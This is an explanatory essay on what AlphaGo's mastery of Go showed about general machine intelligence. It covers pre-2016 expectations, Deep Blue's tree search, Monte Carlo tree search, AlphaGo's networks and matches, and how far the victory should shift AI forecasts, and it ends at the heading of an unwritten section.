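# What mastering Go shows about general machine intelligence

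## Go, general intelligence, and what a champion program was expected to show (before 2016)

Go is a two-player board game most popular in China, Japan and Korea. For decades it was the best-known game that computers played badly. In 1997 a machine beat the world chess champion, but Go programs still lost to people with a few months' practice. Many researchers and journalists concluded that beating the best human Go players would require something close to real intelligence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. People have argued ever since about what the victory showed, and much of the argument stems from what they had expected such a program to be.

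### The game

*The Mystery of Go* (Good, 1965) explained the rules to readers of New Scientist in a few columns. The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. A group stays on the board as long as at least one empty point lies next to it. When the opponent fills the last such point, the whole group is removed. A group with two separate holes inside it, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at the same time. The ko rule stops a player from immediately retaking a single stone and so repeating the position. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more territory wins. Go is a perfect-information game because both players always see the whole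 board, and it has no dice or cards.

These few rules leave much room for skill. Good counted about thirty grades of player, each a two-to-one favourite against the grade below, compared with about three in the children's game of Boxes. Players of unequal strength even out a game by letting the weaker player place extra black stones on the board before play begins. The number of these handicap stones later became the usual measure of how far programs lagged behind people.

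### Three claims that a victory might support

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including new ones, as people can. Researchers have proposed stricter, formal measures, but this definition is enough to sort the arguments about Go.

A champion Go program might support three different claims. The boldest is that the program is itself generally intelligent, which is also the easiest to check, by looking at what else the program does. A more cautious claim is that, although the program plays only Go, the method used to build it would also work on very different tasks. The third is that the result makes an early arrival of general machine intelligence more likely.

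The claims are easy to confuse, but a good objection to one may not apply to another. Showing that a Go program cannot hold a conversation refutes the claim about the program but has little bearing on the claim about the method. The claim about the timetable also depends on what people expected beforehand. A win that comes decades early is a reason to revise forecasts, even if the program can do nothing else, but a win in the year everyone expected is not, however clever the method.

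### Game skill and intelligence in people

Part of the expectation came from how people judge one another. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, a history for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2020) compares Go's standing in East Asia to that of chess in the West, and writes that the elites of Confucian societies connected Go with education, scholarship and creativity for centuries. According to Good, skill at Go counted towards promotion in many Japanese firms in the 1960s. These customs rest on the idea that someone who masters a hard game will probably do other difficult things well.

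Psychologists have measured how far this holds for chess, where tournament ratings give an objective scale of skill. In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Reasoning on unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at between 0.22 and 0.25, with an average of 0.24. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so test scores accounted for only about 6% of the differences in chess skill.

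The correlation was even smaller among the players who matter most for an argument about champions. For reasoning on unfamiliar problems, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 in samples of unranked players and 0.14 in ranked ones, and 0.32 among the young and 0.11 among adults. Full IQ tests gave an average correlation of 0.10, which was not statistically significant. That average is fragile because it rests on six results, and one group of elite young players, among whom those with higher IQ scores tended to play worse, lowered it from 0.24.

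The decline is hard to interpret. Ranked players differ less from each other in skill, and a narrow range shrinks any correlation. Nearly all the adults in the samples were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the data cannot separate the effect of age from that of skill level. Players in the five studies that reported full IQ averaged about 120, well above the population mean of 100. Chess players therefore score higher than most people, but the tests are poor at predicting which good players are best.

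These figures are for chess, and Go may differ, but the available evidence on how Go professionals train suggests that practice matters a great deal there too. Epstein (2022) notes in *Playing for More than the Win* that top young Japanese students attend boarding schools where Go is the entire curriculum and often turn professional by age 12.

Even a strong correlation between game skill and other abilities in people would not carry over to machines. These abilities go together in people because the same brain learns the game, the language and the arithmetic. But an engineer can build a program that plays chess and does nothing else, and its skill at chess is no evidence of any other ability. The question before 2016 was therefore whether there was a game that no such single-purpose program could master.

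### Chess as the first candidate

Chess was the obvious game to try. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw used chess to study thought. Their late-1950s program, NSS, was meant to imitate the way human grandmasters play, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. Hsu writes that the earliest AI pioneers expected work on games to lead naturally to human-level intelligence.

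The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated this expectation most clearly in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess programs. "They will be programs of general intelligence," he wrote, and they might refuse a game because they were bored and would rather talk about poetry. This unqualified claim about the program could be tested, and it was wrong, since chess programs came to beat the best human players without having general intelligence.

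Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, relied mainly on tree search.

1. From the current position, the program lists every legal move.
2. For each move it lists every reply by the opponent, then its own answers to each reply, and so on. The result is a branching tree of possible continuations.
3. At some depth time runs out. The program gives each position at the ends of the branches a score, using a formula known as an evaluation function.
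4. It carries the scores back towards the root. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the score that is worst for itself, since it assumes a capable opponent. Where it is to move itself, it takes the best.
5. It plays the move with the best resulting score.

Suppose that move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and 0, and that move B allows a reply leading to −5. Move A is worth 0, because the opponent will choose the reply that leads to 0. Once the program finds the −5, it can reject move B without examining the other replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. It doesn't change the program's final choice, and when the program happens to examine the best moves first, it reduces the number of positions to examine to roughly the square root of the full number.

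A simple evaluation function for chess counts material, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and adds terms for factors such as king safety. Epstein recounts that Deep Blue's function had 8,000 terms, which its builders tuned by hand on thousands of expert games with the help of grandmasters. The machine usually searched six to eight moves ahead and occasionally as many as twenty. It also had an opening library drawn from more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and stored solutions for positions with five or fewer pieces. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) puts its top speed at 330 million positions a second, compared with the few dozen that Kasparov could consider before he had to decide.

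A program with this design could not talk about poetry. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved when he wrote after the earlier match, which Kasparov won in 1996. He pointed out that Deep Blue played superbly but could not answer a beginner's questions, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In his view, Kasparov had won because he could step back from the game, work out where the machine was weak and steer play toward those weaknesses, which Deep Blue could not do.

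After Deep Blue won, McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that a year earlier he had told his students to expect many more years of human supremacy. He also observed that many people were now rushing to declare the result irrelevant to the future of AI. Hofstadter himself came to see little in the result, and in The Dish he responds "so what?" to the fact that Deep Blue plays very good chess.

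I think this revision was reasonable, if made openly, though it may look like moving the goalposts. AI researchers have long complained that people call a task unintelligent as soon as a machine manages it. But Hofstadter had held that only general intelligence could produce champion chess, and Deep Blue was a counterexample, so it was right to stop treating champion chess as proof of general intelligence. It was still an open question whether a machine could master the next game without general intelligence too.

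### Why Deep Blue's method failed on Go

After the match some critics argued that IBM's team had tailored its methods to one narrow problem, and they named Go as a better test. Good had already described Go as harder for computers in 1965. He wrote that a program could play a reasonable game only if someone formalised the principles of good strategy or designed a program that learns. He thought these principles were more qualitative and mysterious than those of chess. An experienced player often cannot explain to a beginner why one move is better than another, except to say that it looks influential or too timid, and hardly anyone had made progress in turning such judgements into numbers. Good was writing only about difficulty and did not say that a strong Go program would be intelligent in any wider sense.

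Part of the difficulty is the number of possible moves. The average number of legal moves in a position, which computer scientists call the branching factor, is about 35 in chess. For Go, estimates of the average run from about 200 to 250, and the first player has 361 points to choose from. If a chess game lasts 80 turns, counting each player's move as one turn, the number of possible lines of play is about

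$$35^{80} \approx 10^{123},$$

and if a game of Go lasts 150 turns, it is about

$$250^{150} \approx 10^{360}.$$

The game lengths are round figures, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values. Even with 200 possible moves per turn instead of 250, the Go figure is around $10^{345}$. The chess figure is close to mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 estimate of $10^{120}$, which according to Dr. Dobb's is larger than the number of atoms in the known universe.

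These famous totals explain less than they seem to. No computer could search all $10^{123}$ lines of chess either, yet programs came to beat the best human players. A program's strength depends on how far it can look ahead in the time it has and how well it judges the positions where it stops.

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), by the science writer George Johnson, appeared two months after Kasparov's defeat and compared searching fourteen individual moves ahead in chess and in Go. In chess, this produces $35^{14}$ final positions, more than a billion trillion, which pruning reduces to some 50 or 60 billion. In Go, about ten thousand trillion positions remain even after pruning. At Deep Blue's rate of about 200 million positions a second, choosing a single Go move would take a year and a half.

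A Go program could search less deeply than a chess program. With three minutes a move, Deep Blue's speed and the best possible pruning, it would look about nine moves ahead, compared with nearly fourteen in chess. That is a serious loss, but faster hardware would have reduced it year by year. The lack of a usable evaluation function was the worse problem, because faster hardware would not solve it.

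In Go all the stones are alike, so there is no material to add up, and no single piece decides the game. Counting territory mid-game is a poor guide to who is ahead, since one stone can turn a large enclosure into a captured one. Strong players sense whether a group is alive (the opponent can no longer capture it) or dead (nothing can save it), which may depend on a single point. That point can be far away, as in Good's example of a ladder. The attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it only one way out at each step. The chase normally succeeds, but if the defender has a single stone somewhere in its path, the fleeing group connects to it and the attacker's own position collapses. Two positions can therefore look identical in the corner where the fight begins and have opposite outcomes, and a program that looks nine moves ahead will often stop before it reaches the defender's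 stone.

Go programmers therefore tried to write human knowledge into their programs. David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, gave The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns, each with suggested moves, and some 200 strategic notions such as attacking a weak group. The program used these to narrow the roughly 200 legal moves to five or ten worth examining. Fotland told The New York Times that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program had to play "smart like a person". His program was still weak, though it was among the strongest of its day.

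### What people expected of a Go champion in 1997

Johnson himself wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". He was more careful than Hofstadter, because he claimed only that a winning program would mark progress towards general intelligence, not that the program would have it. His view is therefore closest to the claim about the timetable. The article also contains the best-known forecast about Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, thought a computer might take a hundred years or even longer to beat humans. His evidence was that any reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair measure of the programs of 1997, but it gave no information about how quickly they would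 improve, and the computer victory came 19 years later.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, was interested in Go for a different reason. He had long liked the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning it could do for the field what the fruit fly had done for genetics. In *AI as Sport*, published in Science, McCarthy (1997) complained that researchers had spoiled the experiment by chasing tournament results. He compared them to geneticists who had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. Early chess programs had selected promising moves and reused conclusions from similar positions, as people do. Programmers dropped both methods when raw speed turned out to win more games.

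McCarthy thought Go would not allow this. A position can have up to 361 moves, so even a computer has to select among them. He also considered it "absolutely necessary" in Go to divide the board into separate areas, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. To show what chess programs lacked, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would treat it as several smaller fights, but existing kinds of programs could no longer search deeply. McCarthy valued Go because it would force researchers to find out how this kind of division works.

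Go programmers often made similar claims. Martin Mueller, an Austrian who had written a Go program at a Japanese government laboratory, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* that playing a game well raised the same kinds of questions as solving problems in real life. The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) reported that Fotland expected a strong Go program to teach researchers more about making computers "think like people" than a strong chess program would. These are early versions of the claim about the method, and they are much easier to defend than Hofstadter's prediction, but they assume that the winning program would come out of research into human thinking.

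People commonly expected that a program would need human-like judgement to beat them at Go, and that a machine with such judgement would be on the way to general intelligence. Their premises were well supported: exhaustive search does not work on Go, and people succeed at it by recognising patterns and exercising judgement. But it follows that a program must play as people do only if the sole alternative is to search everything. Hofstadter's prediction about chess had failed because he, too, considered too few of the methods a program might use. And even a program with good judgement about Go positions need not have good judgement about anything else.

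### Monte Carlo tree search

For several years the expectation looked safe because Go programs were so weak. In 1998 very strong players could give them a handicap of 25 to 30 stones and still win. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses a game from that August's US Go Congress in which the program The Many Faces of Go received 29 stones. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) summarised a newspaper report that said no program had yet got beyond the level of a casual player.

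The change came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 and named after the casino because it relies on chance. The method estimates how good a position is by playing many quick games from it to the end, without searching every possible sequence of moves or imitating people. For each move, a program repeats four steps thousands of times.

1. Selection: it walks down the tree of positions it has stored so far, at each point choosing a move by a formula.
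2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Playout: from there it finishes the game with random or nearly random moves and counts up who has won.
4. Update: it records the win or loss for every move along the path it took.

When time runs out, the program typically plays the move that it has tried most often.

The selection formula has to balance two needs. The program should spend its time on moves that have done well, but it should not give up on a move that had bad luck in its first few games. A standard solution is to choose the move $i$ with the largest value of

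$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $w_i$ is the number of wins that followed, $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant that the programmer sets. The left-hand term is the move's winning rate so far, and the right-hand term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

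Suppose a program has made 100 tries from a position, with $c = 1$. Move A has won 36 of 60, move B 15 of 30 and move C 4 of 10. A has the best record, but the formula gives A about 0.88, B 0.89 and C 1.08, so the program tries C next. If C then wins only two of its next seven games, its value falls to about 0.88 and the program turns to B. In the long run most of the tries go to the move that really is best, so the tree grows much deeper along promising lines than elsewhere.

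This dealt with both of the obstacles that had stopped Deep Blue's approach. The program no longer needs to search all 200 or so moves to the same depth. It also no longer needs a formula for judging an unfinished position, because it can run each playout to the end, where a game of Go is easy to score. Random games can be a poor guide to what good players would do, especially where one side must find a precise series of moves that random play will nearly always miss. This mattered less than people had feared, because as the program runs more playouts, the stored tree comes to contain more of the good replies, and the random part of each game begins later.

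The procedure also does not divide the board into separate fights, a step McCarthy had thought essential. In its basic form it uses no Go knowledge beyond the rules and scoring, although programmers added patterns to make the playouts more sensible. AlphaGo later combined this kind of search with neural networks.

The handicaps in games against professionals show how strong Go programs had become. Strong amateurs are ranked in steps called dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale that runs up to 9. By 2009 programs could hold a low amateur dan rank on an internet server. In 2010 MogoTW beat Catalin Taranu, a 5-dan professional, with a handicap of seven stones. In 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, in Tokyo in March 2013, also with four stones.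 Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes an article that mentioned this win alongside the hundred-year forecast from 1997.

In fifteen years the gap had narrowed from more than 25 stones to about four. These programs could only play Go, so by 2013 there was already good reason to doubt that strong play needed general intelligence. One could still argue that the last four stones would be different, and that random playouts might take a program no further than the level of a good amateur. The even games gave this argument some support. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match without handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

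## AlphaGo in 2016: how it won and what people concluded

In 2014 the best Go programs still needed about four handicap stones against professionals. AlphaGo closed that gap within two years. It kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who is ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described the design in Nature six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol.

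A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts so that the output moves closer to a target. AlphaGo's networks treat the board as an image of 19 by 19 points and pass it through a stack of layers that respond to patterns in small, overlapping patches. DeepMind took this design from image recognition.

### Learning which moves to consider

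A policy network gives each possible move a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind first trained one to imitate people, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an internet server. If a person had played move $a$ in position $s$, training shifted the weights $\sigma$ in the direction that made that move more probable:

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

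After three weeks of training, the network predicted the human move in 57% of unseen test positions. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog, gave the previous record as 44%. That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because 44% was the best result from other research groups. Four members of the team had already reached about 55% with an earlier network in 2014.

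The network that scored 57% was also too slow for matches. It averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match version took about 5 milliseconds and scored 55.4%. When both networks played their top-rated moves without search, the slow one won 69% of the games. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because AlphaGo had time to examine far fewer positions.

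Imitation rewards a network for matching people, which is not quite the same as winning. In the second stage a copy of the network therefore played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. This is reinforcement learning through self-play, and the rule for changing the weights, now called $\rho$, has one extra factor:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\,z_t$$

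Here $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made move $a_t$ won and −1 if they lost. Training makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. This lowers the probability of good moves in lost games too, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side. The network played opponents drawn at random from a pool of its older versions, which kept it from adapting only to its latest version.

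The new network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

### Learning who is ahead

Deep Blue's approach had not worked on Go because there was no usable evaluation function for the game. AlphaGo's value network provides one. It takes a position and returns a number, close to +1 if the player to move will probably win and close to −1 if that player will probably lose.

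DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network, which predicted a game's result from a position, on positions from human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million self-play games and trained the network on only one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network evaluated new positions almost as well as those it had trained on.

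Silver and colleagues reported that the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-trained policy network, while using 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search uses both networks

AlphaGo's search follows the same cycle as earlier Monte Carlo programs, but the networks change how it selects moves and how it evaluates positions. At each position in the tree it chooses the move with the largest value of

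$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of trying move $a$, on a scale from −1 to +1. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the move has been tried, the sum counts the tries of all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move. If two moves have been tried equally often, the older formula gives them equal bonuses, while this one gives a larger bonus to the move with the higher probability.

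To evaluate a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo combines two estimates,

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z,$$

where $v$ is the value network's output and $z$ is the result of one quick playout to the end of the game. DeepMind set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives them equal weight. A much simpler policy chooses the moves in the playout. It matches the human move only 24% of the time but needs just two microseconds.

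Suppose the program has tried two moves from a position 100 times in all. Move A has probability 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.12. Move B has probability 0.2, 20 tries and an average of 0.05. Their scores are

$$A: 0.12 + 5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{10}{81} \approx 0.49, \qquad B: 0.05 + 5 \times 0.2 \times \frac{10}{21} \approx 0.53.$$

The program tries B because B has had few tries, although A has the better record and the network ranks it higher. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at −0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, scored as −1. The combined evaluation is −0.6, which lowers B's average to about 0.02. B's score is now about 0.48 and A's is still 0.49, so the program returns to A.

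For $P$, DeepMind used the network that imitates people because it gave better results inside the search, even though the self-trained network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### What each part contributed

DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing the parts one at a time and having the resulting programs play each other. It reported the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

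| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| With a simpler pattern-based policy instead of the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

The last row qualifies some of the publicity. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the raw network could defeat state-of-the-art programs that build enormous search trees. This was true of Pachi, but the imitating network won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. AlphaGo's strength came from combining learned judgement with a great deal of looking ahead.

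The designers also supplied some Go knowledge. One input indicated whether a move would capture stones in a ladder, the long diagonal chase that had made nine-move searches unreliable, and others counted the empty points next to each group. These inputs helped, but the networks did not depend heavily on them. A network that received only the stones and the recent moves predicted 54.7% of human moves, compared with 55.4% for the match version. With this plainer network, the program won 34% of games against the match version.

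### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four handicap stones, the same handicap Crazy Stone had when it beat a former Japanese champion in 2013.

In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), played Fan Hui in London. Fan was the reigning European champion and a 2-dan professional. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count toward the match. Fan won two of these, which shows that a mid-ranking professional could still beat the program.

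Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles. He expected to win easily, and Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian specialist in game programs, also thought Lee would win. Lee and AlphaGo played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars. AlphaGo won four games to one, losing only the fourth.

Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on a line where professionals would hardly have considered it. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating on the game, called the move creative and unique. DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

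The selection formula shows how a search that starts from human habits can arrive at such a move. With the published constant of 5, an untried move with probability 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 tries of other moves and 0.5 after a million. The program does not try the move at first, but it does so as the bonus grows or the usual moves turn out badly, and it keeps returning to the move if the results are good. Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy its training games, but weaker evidence of broader creativity, because the program was choosing among a few hundred legal moves with a fixed measure of success.

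In the fourth game, Lee let AlphaGo build influence in the centre and then relied on invading it to win. Most commentators thought he was losing until move 78, when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Eight moves later that estimate fell sharply, and AlphaGo played a series of very poor moves before resigning.

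The commentator David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo search, which can overlook a decisive line because it rarely tries moves that look unlikely. His explanation fits the formula, though he offered it before anyone had published an analysis of the game. It also fits Davis's 1996 observation about chess that a strong human could win by steering play towards a machine's weaknesses, and Lee found one such position in five games.

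### Learned intuition and general-purpose methods

Michael Nielsen, a computer scientist, made the most careful argument for AlphaGo's wider importance in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, a column for Quanta Magazine. He asked whether AlphaGo's techniques would be useful beyond Go, setting aside the usual points about Go being harder than chess. He thought Deep Blue's techniques had not been useful elsewhere, because its evaluation function mostly restated what people already knew about chess. For example, it had a rule for how much a pawn obstructs the rook behind it when the pawn can move aside by capturing. Nobody had managed to write such rules for the "good shape" that Go players see in a position, but AlphaGo learned something similar from examples.

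Nielsen saw this as part of a broader trend. DeepMind had already built a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari video games, many of them better than human experts, and other researchers had trained networks to transfer a painter's style to a photograph. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also emphasised that AlphaGo's algorithms were more general-purpose than those of earlier game programs. Silver and Hassabis hoped their methods might one day help model the climate and analyse complex diseases.

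These are versions of the claim about the method. They were reasonable hopes with some support in 2016, but the match did not test them. Monte Carlo tree search had spread from Go to planning and scheduling after 2006, as Silver and colleagues pointed out. However, the Atari network was a separate system with a different training procedure, and nobody had yet tried AlphaGo's full combination of networks and search on a very different task.

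Nielsen himself warned against concluding that general AI was only a few years away now that computers could handle intuition as well as logic. He argued that "intuition" is a single word for many different abilities, and that success with one is little evidence of success with the others. He also noted that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make a network misclassify it, and that AlphaGo had needed 150,000 human games, while a person learns a great deal from far fewer. DeepMind also said that AlphaGo was still a long way from general intelligence.

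### What Go leaves out

The computer scientists Toby Walsh and Subbarao Kambhampati stressed that Go leaves out much of intelligence. DeepMind could generate 30 million games to train AlphaGo because a short program can simulate Go perfectly and every finished game has a definite winner. Someone training a machine to run a school or negotiate a contract has neither a perfect simulator nor an agreed score. Other critics added that people can learn from a single example or from vague feedback, and can cope when their surroundings change. They said researchers did not know how to give neural networks these abilities without a lot of engineering for each task.

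Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, rejected the suggestion that AI needed no further breakthroughs. He argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without anyone labelling examples or giving rewards, and that researchers did not yet know how to make machines learn that way.

The Irish Times (2016) quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who said after the Fan Hui match that AlphaGo did not have "really human-level understanding". Calo then wondered whether a program that can understand Go might understand much more. The two remarks are compatible because the second is about AlphaGo's method rather than the program itself.

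On the eve of the Lee match, Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, drew a more useful distinction in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He thought researchers had made real progress on general approaches for building narrow systems. One procedure could produce an Atari player, and a related one a Go player, but each program did only its own task. A general approach for building general systems would also have to produce programs that carried over what they learned from one task to the next, and Brundage saw no comparable breakthrough in that area. So even if the claim about the method had been fully proven, it would have promised many specialised programs rather than a single program with general intelligence.

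Brundage also doubted that the method was as independent of Go as DeepMind suggested. Several members of the team were experts on computer Go, and their experience shaped the choice of networks and the order of the training stages. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari algorithm to Go.

### When experts expected Go to fall

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people widely repeated that the victory had come ten years early. Silver and colleagues wrote that the field had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and some commentators took this as a sign that AI as a whole was moving faster than expected.

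Some forecasts were far off. In 1997 Piet Hut predicted that it would take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans at Go, but it took 19. Rémi Coulom, who introduced Monte Carlo tree search and wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that it might take another ten years, and it took two. Others came much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted that computers would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. When Brundage asked in 2015 how long it would take, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said five years at most.

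There was no proper survey of experts, so nobody knows which of these views was typical. Brundage attributes the "ten years early" story to people remembering the pessimistic forecasts and forgetting the rest. He has a point, since the one forecast based on measured progress was nearly right. But Yamashita's forecast was a single extrapolation, and progress slowed afterward, so an update in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

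Go programs had also started improving again before AlphaGo became known. Facebook's darkforest, which chose its moves with a neural network, gained two or three amateur ranks within months when its makers added tree search. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on an internet Go server, reportedly because its makers had added neural networks. By then, combining a good move-predicting network with tree search was an obvious next step, and the main difficulty was making it fast enough.

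### How much of the jump was hardware

Brundage also asked whether AlphaGo would have been ahead of the trend on ordinary hardware. He argued that with a single GPU it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while he could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people was also large for computer Go.

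DeepMind's ratings only partly support Brundage's argument about hardware. On one machine with two seconds a move, AlphaGo scored 2181 with one GPU, 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. The one-GPU version was about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win roughly four games in five. A second GPU, still modest hardware, raised the lead to about 800 points. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs but ranked only 5 dan on the internet server, below Crazy Stone's best rank of 6 dan. Those ranks come from different conditions than DeepMind's tournament, but they make it unlikely that hardware alone explains the jump. Brundage also wrote that AlphaGo outperformed every existing program even without tree search. He may have been thinking of the version without playouts, which still searched.

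Extra hardware helped less once AlphaGo already had a lot of it. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, along with many more CPUs, raised its rating by only 278 Elo points. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concludes from the same data that exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear growth in Elo, so doing better would require new algorithms. However, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in those odds.

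Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but that it was unclear whether it was ahead of a trend that took hardware, data and effort into account. This weakens the case for a sudden leap in algorithms. But if a company can get a result several years early by assigning twenty good researchers and a lot of computers to it, the same may happen with other tasks. He also observed that changes in hardware alone had moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The range of human skill may therefore be narrow, and a program could cross it quickly.

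### How far the victory should shift a forecast

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For the claim about the timetable, the hypothesis might be that general machine intelligence will arrive within twenty years. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Someone starts with a 20% belief in this hypothesis, and thinks a Go victory by 2016 had probability 0.9 if general intelligence is near and 0.6 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

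$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

The victory raises the belief in an early date only slightly, from 20% to about 27%, because a win was also fairly likely if general intelligence is far away.

The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how surprising the victory was. If they were 0.15 and 0.10, the victory would have been a shock either way, but the belief would again rise to 27%. Raising it above 50% would take something like 0.5 and 0.1, which would mean thinking that a program was very unlikely to win by 2016 unless the field was also close to solving most other problems of intelligence.

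In 1997 many people would have accepted such numbers, because they believed that only human-like judgement could win at Go. That belief was hard to defend by 2016, because programs that could only play Go had come within four stones of professionals, and AlphaGo closed the remaining gap with networks that judged only Go positions. Lee's defeat also adds less evidence than Fan Hui's, since the same program won both matches and was likely to be stronger by March. Someone who had revised their forecast after the first match should not apply the full ratio again after the second.

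## Learning from the rules alone: the 2017 claim about "the most challenging of domains"

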